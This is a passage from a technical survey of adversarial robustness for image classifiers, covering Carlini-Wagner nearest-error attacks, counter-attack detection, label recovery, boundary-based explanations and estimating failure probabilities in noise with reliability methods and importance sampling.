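This problem splits into a separate one for each input x, which is to find the point z that maximises loss(z) − λ‖z − x‖². If the loss is −f, where f is the Carlini-Wagner function with κ = 0, dividing by −λ turns this into minimising

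‖z − x‖² + (1/λ) · f(z)

This is the Carlini-Wagner L2 objective with c = 1/λ. For a finite dataset that meets the error-bound condition from the section on the attack, one small enough λ works for every input, and the attacker's best choice is then exactly the adversarial distribution. For the toy input (0.6, 0.8), c must be at least 0.08, so any λ up to 12.5 is small enough.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that the best map from inputs to destinations is cyclically monotone, meaning that no exchange of destinations can reduce the total squared distance. A map to nearest misclassified points has this property for inputs with the same label, because no input is closer to another input's destination than to its own. Attacks that treat each input separately may not have it. In one dimension, gradient ascent with small enough steps never produces an exchange like the one between 0.3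 and 0.7 above, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which it does.

The Monge gap measures the waste as the average squared distance moved minus the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. In the example with brightnesses 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. The attacker's result falls short of the best possible one by at least λ times this gap. A positive gap among attack points with the same label therefore proves that the attack missed closer errors. A gap of zero doesn't rule out closer errors, because every point could still be too far away.

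They propose two ways to reduce the waste. One alternates gradient ascent on a batch of inputs with an optimal reassignment of the resulting points. The other represents the map as the gradient of a convex neural network, which makes the map cyclically monotone by construction. In tests on CIFAR-10 training and on robust control, the second method gave the strongest overall robustness. Those tests measured the trained models' robustness to attacks and shifts, so they do not show whether either method would bring attack points closer to the nearest misclassified points of a fixed classifier.

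## Closest misclassified points as reference samples for new inputs

One could store the points that the Carlini-Wagner attack returns and measure how far new inputs lie from them, instead of attacking each new input. One could then treat inputs close to the stored points as ones the model is likely to misclassify.

A new input's distance to a stored set of misclassified points differs from its distance to failure because it depends not only on the errors around that input but also on which other inputs someone happened to attack earlier.

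No published study seems to store Carlini-Wagner points and use the distance from new data to them to predict errors. Some studies of attack detection use similar methods. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) links new images in a graph to a stored set of real and adversarial images with known classes. The weight of a link depends on the distance between the two images or between their feature vectors, the numbers that a network computes in its later layers. Feature vectors can match even when two images differ in position or scale, but an attacker can manipulate them more easily.

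*Attack as Defense* (2021) also keeps known benign and adversarial examples, but compares how hard they are to attack instead of where they lie. It attacks the new input, measures how hard the attack was, for example by counting the steps needed to change the label, and finds the K stored examples with the most similar measurements. Suppose the stored adversarial examples took 2, 3 and 4 steps and the benign ones took 30, 40 and 50. A new input that takes 5 steps is closest to the three adversarial examples, so with K = 3 it counts as adversarial.

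Other work uses the Carlini-Wagner attack only to measure each input's own distance to misclassification. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019), for example, ran targeted attacks on 100 MNIST images from each class and averaged the distances for each pair of classes.

A stored set of attack points is also specific to the classifier that was attacked. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* points out that adversarial examples have no real distribution of their own, because they come from the ordinary classes and the behaviour of the attacked classifier. If retraining moves the decision boundary, the stored points will still lie near the old one.

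### Four datasets on a line

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the classifier answers A when x is above zero and B otherwise. Inputs of class A at 1, 2 and 3 all have the same nearest misclassified point, 0, so the stored set is three copies of 0. The table compares this set with four new datasets in which every input has the true label A.

| New inputs | Average distance to the stored points | Accuracy |
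|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02 | 100% |
| −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 100% |
| −5, −6, −7 | 6 | 0% |

Distance to the stored misclassified points does not determine whether a model will fail on new inputs. The model can classify all of them correctly when they lie very close to those points, and misclassify all of them when they lie far away.

The distance from a new input to a stored error with the same label is an upper bound on the input's distance to failure, so a small distance shows that an error is nearby. The inputs at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 are correct, but a change of 0.03 would make all of them fail. A large distance doesn't show that an input is far from failure. The inputs at 5, 6 and 7 on this line are far from any error, but a classifier with a more complicated boundary could have unstored errors right next to them.

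### What labels and margins add

An input at 0.01 is classified correctly if its true class is A and misclassified if its true class is B. Inputs of class B at −1, −2 and −3 have their closest errors at the same boundary as the class A inputs, so the stored points for the two classes coincide. Without labels, the stored points don't show whether the input at 0.01 is misclassified.

The classifier's output shows which side of the boundary an input is on, but the true label is needed to tell whether that side is correct. Someone who has the true labels can find the accuracy by counting errors, without using the stored set.

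The margin combines a point's true label with the side of the boundary it falls on. In this example, the margin equals x for class A, so its sign shows whether the classifier is right and its size gives the distance to the boundary. Without the true label, the gap between the two largest logits still gives the margin's size but not its sign.

Photographs raise another difficulty because each attack point lies very close to the image it came from. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If two images typically differ by 0.1 per value, their L2 distance is √3072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5. Carlini and Wagner's attack moved CIFAR-10 images by 0.17 on average. Replacing a stored photograph with an attack point 0.17 away changes the distance to a new photograph by at most 0.17, or about 3%. The distance to the stored attack points is therefore almost the same as the distance to the original photographs, and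 depends very little on the classifier.

Distance to ordinary data can also help predict failure, but the risk may rise with distance rather than fall. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) measured the average distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, using a network's features. On adversarially trained networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR, attacks tended to succeed more often as this distance grew. The shortcut, by contrast, would treat images close to the stored points as more likely to fail. The paper's result concerns distances between features, so it may not apply to distances between pixels.

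### Dataset distance and accuracy

Researchers have also tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from the distance between whole datasets. Two common measures are the Fréchet distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the previous section, both usually computed on a network's features.

The Fréchet distance compares the means and spreads of two datasets. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean feature vectors and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together, then

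Fréchet distance² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

MMD uses a kernel, a function k that is large for similar points and small for dissimilar ones:

MMD² = average k within dataset 1 + average k within dataset 2 − 2 × average k between the datasets

The measure is zero when the two datasets are identical and grows as points resemble their own dataset more than the other. *PixelDefend* (2017) notes that a test based on this comparison needs many suspicious inputs, so it is not suited to judging a single input.

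Neither measure solves the problem on the line. The datasets at 5, 6, 7 and at −5, −6, −7 have accuracies of 100% and 0%, but both have a Fréchet distance of √(36 + 0.67) ≈ 6.06 from the stored points at zero. Their MMDs from those points are also equal for any kernel that depends only on the distance between two points.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, found a similar problem with real images. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. They then compared the network's accuracy on each corrupted test set with the distance between that set's features and those of the training data.

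| Measure | Distances of two test sets | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 223.36 and 224.04 | 61.06% and 46.99% |
| MMD | 87.63 and 88.35 | 66.53% and 47.73% |

The distances in each pair differ by less than 1%, while the accuracies differ by 14 and 19 percentage points. Xie and colleagues suggest that some changes in the features may have little effect on the classifier's answers. Because these pairs were selected, they show that distance can be a misleading guide to accuracy, but they don't show that the two are unrelated across all corruptions. The experiment also measured distance from ordinary training data rather than from misclassified points.

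Their alternative, the dispersion score, needs no reference sample. It groups the new inputs by predicted class and measures how far the centres of the groups lie from the centre of all the features:

score = log( sum over classes of (group size × squared distance to the overall centre) / (number of classes − 1) )

Two groups of 100 inputs centred at −1 and 1 score log 200 ≈ 5.3, while groups centred at −3 and 3 score log 1800 ≈ 7.5. On CIFAR-10-C, a straight line fitted to this score explained 97.2% of the variation in error between test sets. But the score uses no labels either, so if a classifier swapped two well-separated classes, its score would stay the same while its accuracy on them fell to zero.

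### Measuring each new input's own distance

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied eight datasets and found that a network's predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. For a classifier, the constant is often close to the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each probability would approach 10%, so the logits would become almost equal. Kang and colleagues also found that features shrink in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determine the output. Adversarial inputs were among the exceptions to this tendency.

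This pattern fits with a detection method that measures how far each new input is from the decision boundary. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) works on features instead of pixels. The last layer of a network is usually linear, with a weight vector w and a bias b for each class, so a formula gives the distance from a feature vector h to the boundary between the predicted class m and another class k:

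|(w_m − w_k) · h + b_m − b_k| / ‖w_m − w_k‖₂

This distance is again the logit difference divided by its steepness. The detector averages it over the other classes and divides the average by the distance between h and the mean of the training features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that the division compares familiar and unfamiliar inputs at equal deviations from that mean, which separates them more sharply.

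The Carlini-Wagner attack served as a check on the formula. The formula gives a lower bound on the distance needed to reach class k, because a third class may still have a higher logit at that boundary. The attack, a targeted L2 attack on the features, gives an upper bound. The two bounds differed by less than 1.5%, so both were close to the true distance. The formula took almost no time, while the attack took 992 milliseconds per image and class, which would add up to more than 16 minutes for one ImageNet image and its 999 other classes.

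*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) instead changes the input until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class, and measures the change in pixels or, to save time, in features. Both methods are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than classification errors. The input at −6 on the line is far from the boundary, but it is still misclassified if its true class is A.

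### Attacking a suspect input again

A stronger use of the attack relies on the fact that, with κ = 0, it returns a point just past the decision boundary. A new attack from that point, called a counter-attack, should therefore have only a short distance to cover. On the toy classifier with margin 3a + 4b − 4, an attack on (0.6, 0.8) might return (0.4776, 0.6368), which is 0.004 past the boundary. A counter-attack has to cover only that distance, compared with 0.2 from the original input.

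Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, proved a result of this kind for the L2 attack on ReLU networks. Let x* be the boundary point towards which the original attack converges, and suppose the attack stops within ε of it. The counter-attack then stays within 3ε of x*, so it ends at most 4ε from its starting point. The theorem makes several assumptions:

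- The original attack succeeds and runs long enough for everything within 3ε of x* to lie in the linear pieces of the network that meet at x*.
- The counter-attack's function f has a nonzero slope on those pieces, and no seam between pieces runs along the decision boundary.
- The counter-attack takes small enough steps, gives f a large enough weight, and stops as soon as the class changes.

As the original attack runs longer, ε shrinks towards zero, while an ordinary image almost never lies exactly on the boundary. In the limit, the length of the counter-attack therefore separates attacked images from ordinary ones perfectly. The proof does not require x* to be the nearest misclassified point, so a short counter-attack shows only that the suspect input is close to the boundary, not that the original attack found the closest error.

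Rottmann and colleagues first tested the method on a two-dimensional problem, where they could satisfy the assumptions. After 2,048 steps of the original attack, the separation was perfect. They then tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using separate images for the attacked and ordinary groups. Each group had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 1,000 for L∞, and 500 ImageNet images. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image needs a shorter counter-attack than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows results where both attacks used the same distance measure.

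| Distance | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet | Original class recovered, CIFAR-10 | Original class recovered, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 91.86% | 98.73% | 99.88% | 100% |
| L2 | 99.13% | 96.04% | 99.94% | 97.20% |
| L∞ | 96.29% | 95.61% | 99.5% | 97.6% |

When the original attack and the counter-attack used different distances, AUROC ranged from 89.23% to 99.73%, so a defender does not need to know which distance the attacker chose.

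A test with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. It would then raise about ten false alarms for every attack. Ordinary inputs near the boundary are the most likely to be flagged, since they, like adversarial inputs, need only a short counter-attack.

Raising κ weakens the sign, because the attack then continues past the boundary. With κ = 1, the attack on the toy classifier ends at (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.2 past the boundary. The original input was also 0.2 from the boundary, so counter-attacks from the two points are equally long and the test cannot tell them apart. This attack has to change the input twice as much as one that stops at the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues left the effect of κ to future work, although they expected some trace of the attack to remain.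 Detectors often fail against attacks designed to evade them, and *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) acknowledges this limitation in its own method.

### Recovering the original label

The high recovery rates in the table suggest that a counter-attack can also correct an error. A car that detects an altered stop sign, for example, still needs to recognize it as a stop sign. In 2026, Morimoto and colleagues developed a correction method that takes an input flagged by a detector and attacks it until its label changes. The method uses the new label as its estimate of the original one.

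They tested the method on 1,000 adversarial examples for each combination of seven attacks and three datasets. The original attacks included Carlini-Wagner, but the re-attacks used fast gradient sign, its iterative version or DeepFool. The table shows results for Carlini-Wagner examples re-attacked with DeepFool.

| Dataset | Mean L2 distance, original attack | Mean L2 distance, re-attack | Original label recovered |
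|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.398 | 0.0010 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.154 | 0.0046 | 99.3% |

The re-attack was between about 30 and 1,400 times shorter than the original attack. On CIFAR-10 it also led almost straight back towards the original image, with a cosine similarity of 0.978 between the re-attack and the reverse of the original change (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

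Recovery can work without such a close match in direction. LocalSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time without using gradients, produced examples for which this similarity was below 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Re-attacks still recovered about 91% of their labels. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the misclassified region bulges into the correct one, so that several directions lead back.

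Targeted attacks are harder to undo because the original class may not border the target class. Suppose a classifier labels numbers above 0 as A, those between −1 and 0 as B, and those below −1 as C. An attack that moves an input from 0.5 into class C ends just below −1. The re-attack moves it back over −1 into B, although the original class was A.

Morimoto and colleagues found that DeepFool recovered fewer labels as the target class became less likely. For Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, it recovered 99.7% of labels when the target was the runner-up class, but 84.5% when the target was the class with the fifth-highest score. On ImageNet, recovery fell from 98.7% to 81.3%. For the fast gradient sign attack, which makes much larger changes, DeepFool recovered only 12.2% of labels on CIFAR-10 when the target was the fifth-highest-scoring class.

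The method depends heavily on the detector because it changes the label of every input the detector flags. If the detector flags an ordinary image that the classifier got right, the correction makes the label wrong.

### Explaining a decision with pairs of points

Points on both sides of the boundary can also help explain a classifier's decision. A local explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. LIME, a common method, samples random points around the input and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. If the input is far from the boundary, nearly all the samples may belong to the same class and show little about what would change the decision.

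Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, sample the boundary more directly:

1. Add small random changes to the input to create a group of neighbours.
2. Attack each neighbour until its label changes.
3. Attack the resulting point until the label changes back, which gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary.
4. Fit a linear classifier to all the pairs and use its weights to explain the decision.

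For the toy classifier, the pairs would lie on either side of the line 3a + 4b = 4. The fitted weights for a and b should then be roughly in the ratio 3 to 4, meaning that a change in b affects the decision a third more than an equal change in a. With more than two classes, the attack in step 3 targets the neighbour's original class, since an untargeted attack could end in a third class.

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six tabular datasets, such as credit records and medical measurements, with three kinds of neural network for each. They used 150 neighbours per input and measured fidelity by R², which is 1 when the simple model reproduces the network's probabilities exactly. ABLE's average R² was between 0.831 and 0.906, depending on the attack, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best competing method. A version of ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations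 of dataset and network.

The comparison somewhat favours ABLE, because its four versions gave it four chances to beat each competitor. Each method also drew test points from its own neighbourhoods, so the fidelity scores were not all measured on the same points. The difference in stability was smaller. Khadka and colleagues changed the input slightly and compared the five most important features before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was between 0.901 and 0.932 for ABLE and 0.903 for the best competitor.

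ABLE used PGD, fast gradient sign, HopSkipJump and a variant of DeepFool, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD gave the highest average fidelity, 0.906. The DeepFool variant, which unlike PGD is designed to find a minimal change, reached 0.898. It is therefore unclear whether the closer points from a Carlini-Wagner attack would improve the explanations enough to justify the extra computation.

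## From the nearest error to the probability of failure

A short distance to failure means that some small change to an input causes an error. The probability that a random disturbance, such as noise from a camera's sensor, causes an error depends on both this distance and the shape of the error set.

### A flat boundary in Gaussian noise

Suppose every pixel of an image receives independent Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the decision boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from the image. Noise parallel to the boundary has no effect, so only the component pointing straight at the boundary matters. That component is a weighted sum of the noise in the individual pixels, and the squares of the weights add up to one, so it also has standard deviation σ. The classifier fails when the component exceeds d:

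probability of failure = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. With d = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the probability of failure is Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%. The toy classifier at (0.6, 0.8), where d = 0.2, gives the same 2.3% for σ = 0.1. Halving σ to 0.05 lowers the probability to Φ(−4), about 1 in 32,000.

The number of pixels n does not appear in the formula, although the typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with it. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that fails 1% of the time in noise with σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, its typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the error, but it causes an error only once in 100 tries because nearly all of that length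 lies in directions that do not affect the classification.

The formula applies to one input at a time, and putting a dataset's mean distance into it can greatly underestimate the average probability of failure. For the five earlier inputs, at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the average probability of failure at σ = 0.1 is 4.1%, almost all of it from the first three. The formula gives 0.003% for their mean distance of 0.4.

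### The design point

Structural engineers do a similar calculation for bridges and buildings, whose loads and strengths are uncertain. They look for the most likely combination of values that causes a failure, called the design point or most probable failure point. If the uncertainties are Gaussian and each variable is measured in standard deviations, the design point is the failing point nearest the mean. Its distance from the mean is the reliability index, which here equals d/σ. The first-order reliability method (FORM) treats the boundary as flat at the design point and uses the formula above. The second-order method (SORM) adds a correction for curvature.

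When all pixels have equal and independent noise, the design point is the nearest misclassified point under L2, which is what the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack looks for when κ = 0. Furon (2024), in *Security of AI/ML*, describes an attack called Boundary Projection whose second stage is inspired by HL-RF, a 1970s engineering algorithm for finding design points. HL-RF replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, moves to the point on that approximation closest to the start, and repeats. In the one-pixel example, where the true distance is 0.4 and DeepFool stopped at 0.6, the next two HL-RF steps would reach 0.42 and 0.4002.

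The design point and the nearest misclassified point differ when some input variables are noisier than others. Suppose that in the toy classifier, a has a standard deviation of 0.1 and b has a standard deviation of 0.02. The design point is then about (0.289, 0.783), which is 3.2 standard deviations from the input and 0.31 away in L2 distance. The nearest misclassified point, (0.48, 0.64), is only 0.2 away, but reaching it means moving b by eight standard deviations. To find the most likely failure, one should divide each variable by its standard deviation before running the attack.

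### Measured distances and error rates in noise

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula in 2019. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level σ that caused errors 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the closest error PGD could find. For a flat boundary, the distance should be 2.33 times that σ. Most results were close to this prediction.

An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the formula. Its measured distances to the nearest error were larger than the formula predicts, so noise caused errors more often than would be expected from those distances. PGD may have missed closer errors, which may explain part of the deviation.

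A noise test can also miss the closest error. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified it as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality uses the error rate to bound the distance to an error, for a boundary of any shape. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 therefore puts at least half of the noisy images within 0.23 of an error. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*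 (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a related bound for a simple high-dimensional dataset. Neither result works in reverse, since a nearby error does not guarantee any particular error rate.

Later experiments found many images for which failure in noise is extremely rare. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, estimated such probabilities by importance splitting. The method starts with a few noisy copies of an image and repeatedly replaces the copy farthest from an error, as measured by the classifier's scores, with a new copy that is closer. With two copies, each replacement roughly halves the remaining probability, so 50 replacements without an error suggest a probability below about 10⁻¹⁵. The actual test uses extra replacements to allow for chance.

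They applied this test to 100 correctly classified ImageNet images, with uniform noise of up to 0.02 in each pixel value. For the network ResNet-50, 81 images passed at a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵. On a different network, Carlini and Wagner had found ImageNet errors at a mean L∞ distance of 0.004, well inside that noise range. The flat-boundary formula can account for both results. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 has a standard deviation of about 0.0115, so at Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 distance of 0.32 the reliability index would be about 28. An index of 8 already gives a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

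The same test and a formal verifier gave different results on some small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The verifier rejected 112 cases, and the test passed nine of them even at a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰. Those nine cases contained errors, but random sampling had almost no chance of finding them.

### How curvature breaks the formula

Suppose an image with 3,072 pixel values receives noise with σ = 0.02, and the classifier fails on everything more than 1 away from the original. The reliability index is 1/0.02 = 50, for which the flat-boundary formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. But the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 1.11, which varies so little that it would fall below 1 less than once in a trillion draws, so failure is almost certain. The formula is wrong here because it counts only how far the noise moves the image in one direction, while this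 boundary surrounds the image and can be crossed in any direction.

Curvature in the other direction can make failure rare even when an error is nearby. Suppose the errors fill only a ball of radius 0.5, whose closest point is 0.01 from the image. The index is 0.5, so the formula gives a failure probability of 31%. But the far side of the ball is 1.01 from the image, and noise with a length of about 1.11 nearly always lands beyond it, so the classifier almost never fails.

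In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues altered what a simulated car's planner perceived, for example by hiding another vehicle for part of a scene. They searched for alterations that scored well on standard measures of perception quality but still made the planner break a driving rule, and found them for two planners across several urban and highway scenarios. These failures were isolated in the planner's input space, so they could be close to correct perception without being likely.

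Even slight curvature can matter in thousands of dimensions. For a large index, the second-order correction multiplies the flat-boundary probability by 1/√(1 − d/R) for each direction in which the boundary bends around the input, and by 1/√(1 + d/R) for each direction in which it bends away, where R is the boundary's radius of curvature in that direction. If R is 1,000 times d, one direction changes the probability by only 0.05%, but if all 3,071 directions along the boundary bend the same way, they change it by a factor of about 4.6. If R is only 100 times d, bending around the input in every direction would multiply the probability by about five million. The result could then exceed one, in which case the correction is no longer valid.

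### Measurements of boundary geometry

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how close and how curved the decision boundary is around 100 CIFAR-10 images. They used a penalty attack to find a nearby error, then searched at right angles to it for the next closest error, and continued for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes to the images became visible only after the 50th direction.

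A single nearest distance can therefore understate the risk. As an extreme case, suppose each of 50 perpendicular directions led to its own flat boundary at an index of 2. One boundary gives a 2.3% probability of failure, but all 50 together give 68%. Real boundaries connect between these directions, so the true effect depends on their shape there. Paiton and colleagues sampled random combinations of the directions and found that the boundary between them usually stayed close to the input but was sometimes much farther away.

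At every boundary point they examined, the surface bent around the input in some directions and away from it in others, so the correction factors partly cancel. The average curvature tended to be negative for ordinarily trained networks. Paiton and colleagues note that any positive curvature at a nearest point must have a radius larger than the distance to the boundary. This limit applies to a boundary that bends around the input, because a tighter curve would come closer to the input than the nearest point does. This suggests that negative curvature means the boundary bends away from the input, which would make failure in noise rarer than the flat formula predicts.

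Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that an adversarially trained network deviated most from the flat-boundary formula. The two results may differ because the studies examined different parts of the boundary. Curvature at an attack point describes the boundary's shape near that point, while noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 5.5, over which the boundary can change shape.

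Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure the size of the decision boundary instead of its distance from an input. They estimate the boundary's area from the volume of a thin layer, or tube, around it, which is roughly the area times the layer's thickness. The toy classifier's boundary is a line of length 1.25 inside the square of valid inputs. About 2.5% of random points in the square lie within 0.01 of the line, and dividing 0.025 by the layer's thickness of 0.02 gives the length. For a network, they draw random points and use the fast gradient sign attack to check which ones are near the boundary.

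On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with lower boundary volume tended to be more accurate. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about the layout of an image. Boundary volume does not give a probability of failure, because the tube includes points on both sides of the boundary and its volume does not account for how likely noise is to reach them. The measurement also depends on the attack, which became less effective far from the data in networks trained long past their best test performance, because many gradients there vanished.

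### Sampling around an attack point

The simplest way to estimate a probability of failure for a boundary of any shape is to add random noise many times and count the errors. Estimating a probability p with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/p samples, or 3.2 million for p = Φ(−4). *SCARCE* (2026) used a million random perturbations per MNIST image as its ground truth. At p = 10⁻⁶, a sample of that size would contain one failure on average, too few for a precise estimate.

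Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let δ be the change that an attack found. Instead of noise centred on zero, draw changes u₁ to u_N from noise with the same σ centred on δ. Each change gets a weight equal to its likelihood under the original noise divided by its likelihood under the shifted noise. For Gaussian noise, this likelihood ratio is

w(u) = exp( (‖δ‖² − 2δ·u) / (2σ²) )

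where δ·u is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The estimated probability of failure is the sum of the weights of the changes that caused errors, divided by N.

On the toy classifier, the nearest misclassified point is at δ = (−0.12, −0.16). With σ = 0.05, about half of the shifted samples are misclassified. A sample at the attack point has a weight of exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003, which corrects for how rarely the original noise goes that far. The table shows how many samples it takes to estimate the toy classifier's probability of failure with a typical error of 10%, depending on where the noise is centred.

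| Centre of the noise | Distance from the input | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 3.2 million |
| Nearest misclassified point | 0.2 | 450 |
| Same direction, 10% farther | 0.22 | 470 |
| Boundary point off to one side | 0.22 | 16,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner point with κ = 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 million |

An attack point that is 10% too far away requires almost no extra samples if it lies in the right direction, but if the same excess comes from a sideways error, the number of samples needed rises about 35-fold. Setting κ to 1 loses most of the benefit, because noise centred that far into the error region seldom lands near the boundary, where most of the region's probability lies.

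Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, applied this idea to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They compared it with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which finds where to centre the noise by repeatedly moving towards the samples closest to failing. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models, but acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images. Sideways errors may contribute to this size limit, since they multiply the number of samples needed and can occur in more directions when the image is larger.

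Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) offers plain sampling, FORM and importance sampling for neural networks. The last two need the most probable failure point, which users can search for with a Newton method or with attacks from Foolbox, a library that includes the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The approach extends beyond images. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) argues that any method for finding failing inputs can become an importance sampler if one can compute the likelihood ratios. An attack that returns a single point does not supply those ratios, so the user has to place a known distribution around that point, such as the shifted Gaussian.

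### Failure regions that the attack missed

Importance sampling can give an estimate of the failure probability that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose errors begin four standard deviations from an input in one direction and three in the opposite direction, and the attack finds only the farther region. Sampling with noise centred on that region gives an estimate of about 0.003%. The true probability is 0.14%, about 44 times as high.

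The estimate is correct on average over infinitely many repetitions, but this does not help in practice because the missed region lies seven standard deviations from the new centre, where only about one sample in a trillion would reach it. Such a sample would have a weight of at least 480 million. Until one appears, the samples agree closely, and the usual estimate of the sampling error does not reflect the missed region.

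Sampling around several attack points reduces this danger. These points can come from running a targeted attack on each wrong class from several starting points. Each sample's weight is then the original likelihood divided by the average likelihood under all the shifted distributions. Drawing some samples from the original noise also helps. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10, and a missed region with a substantial probability will show up among them. Both kinds of sample can still miss a rare region.

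Bai, Huang and colleagues search more systematically. They use mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation, to find the "dominating points" of the failure set one after another, and centre the sampling on them. This can find failure regions that gradient-based attacks miss, but like other exact methods it becomes slow for large networks.

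## What the choice of distance decides

As the toy classifier showed, the nearest misclassified point depends on which distance is used. Under a different distance, it may even belong to a different wrong class.

### One changed number or all of them

For a linear classifier, the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Call the list of weights w. Hölder's inequality limits how much a change δ can lower this margin:

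fall in margin ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Some change always reaches this limit, so the distance to failure under Lp is the margin divided by ‖w‖_q, the dual norm of the weights. The toy classifier has weights 3 and 4, and its margin at (0.6, 0.8) is 1.

| Distance | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to failure | Nearest misclassified point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest weight, 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0.6, 0.55) |
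| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (0.48, 0.64) |
| L∞ | Sum of the weights, 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (0.457, 0.657) |

A unit of change in a or in b adds the same amount to the L1 distance, so the closest misclassified point differs from the original only in b, which has the larger weight. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, so once b has moved, moving a by the same amount doesn't increase the distance.

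The difference grows with the number of pixels. Suppose a 784-pixel image has a margin of 2, one pixel has a weight of 2 and the other 783 have a weight of 1. The nearest error under L1 changes only the pixel with weight 2, turning it from white to black. The nearest error under L∞ changes every pixel by 2/785 ≈ 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level.

The choice of distance can also change which wrong class is nearest. Suppose the toy classifier has a third class whose logit is 1.1 below the correct one, and this gap shrinks by 6 for each unit that a falls, regardless of b. The third class is then 1.1/6 ≈ 0.183 away under all three distances. It is the nearest wrong class under L1 and L2, but under L∞ the original wrong class is nearer, at 0.143.

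### How concentrated L1 changes need to be

The linear case suggests that L1 attacks should change a few pixels a lot. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues tested how much three L1 attacks depend on such large changes. They kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one pixel value at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255.

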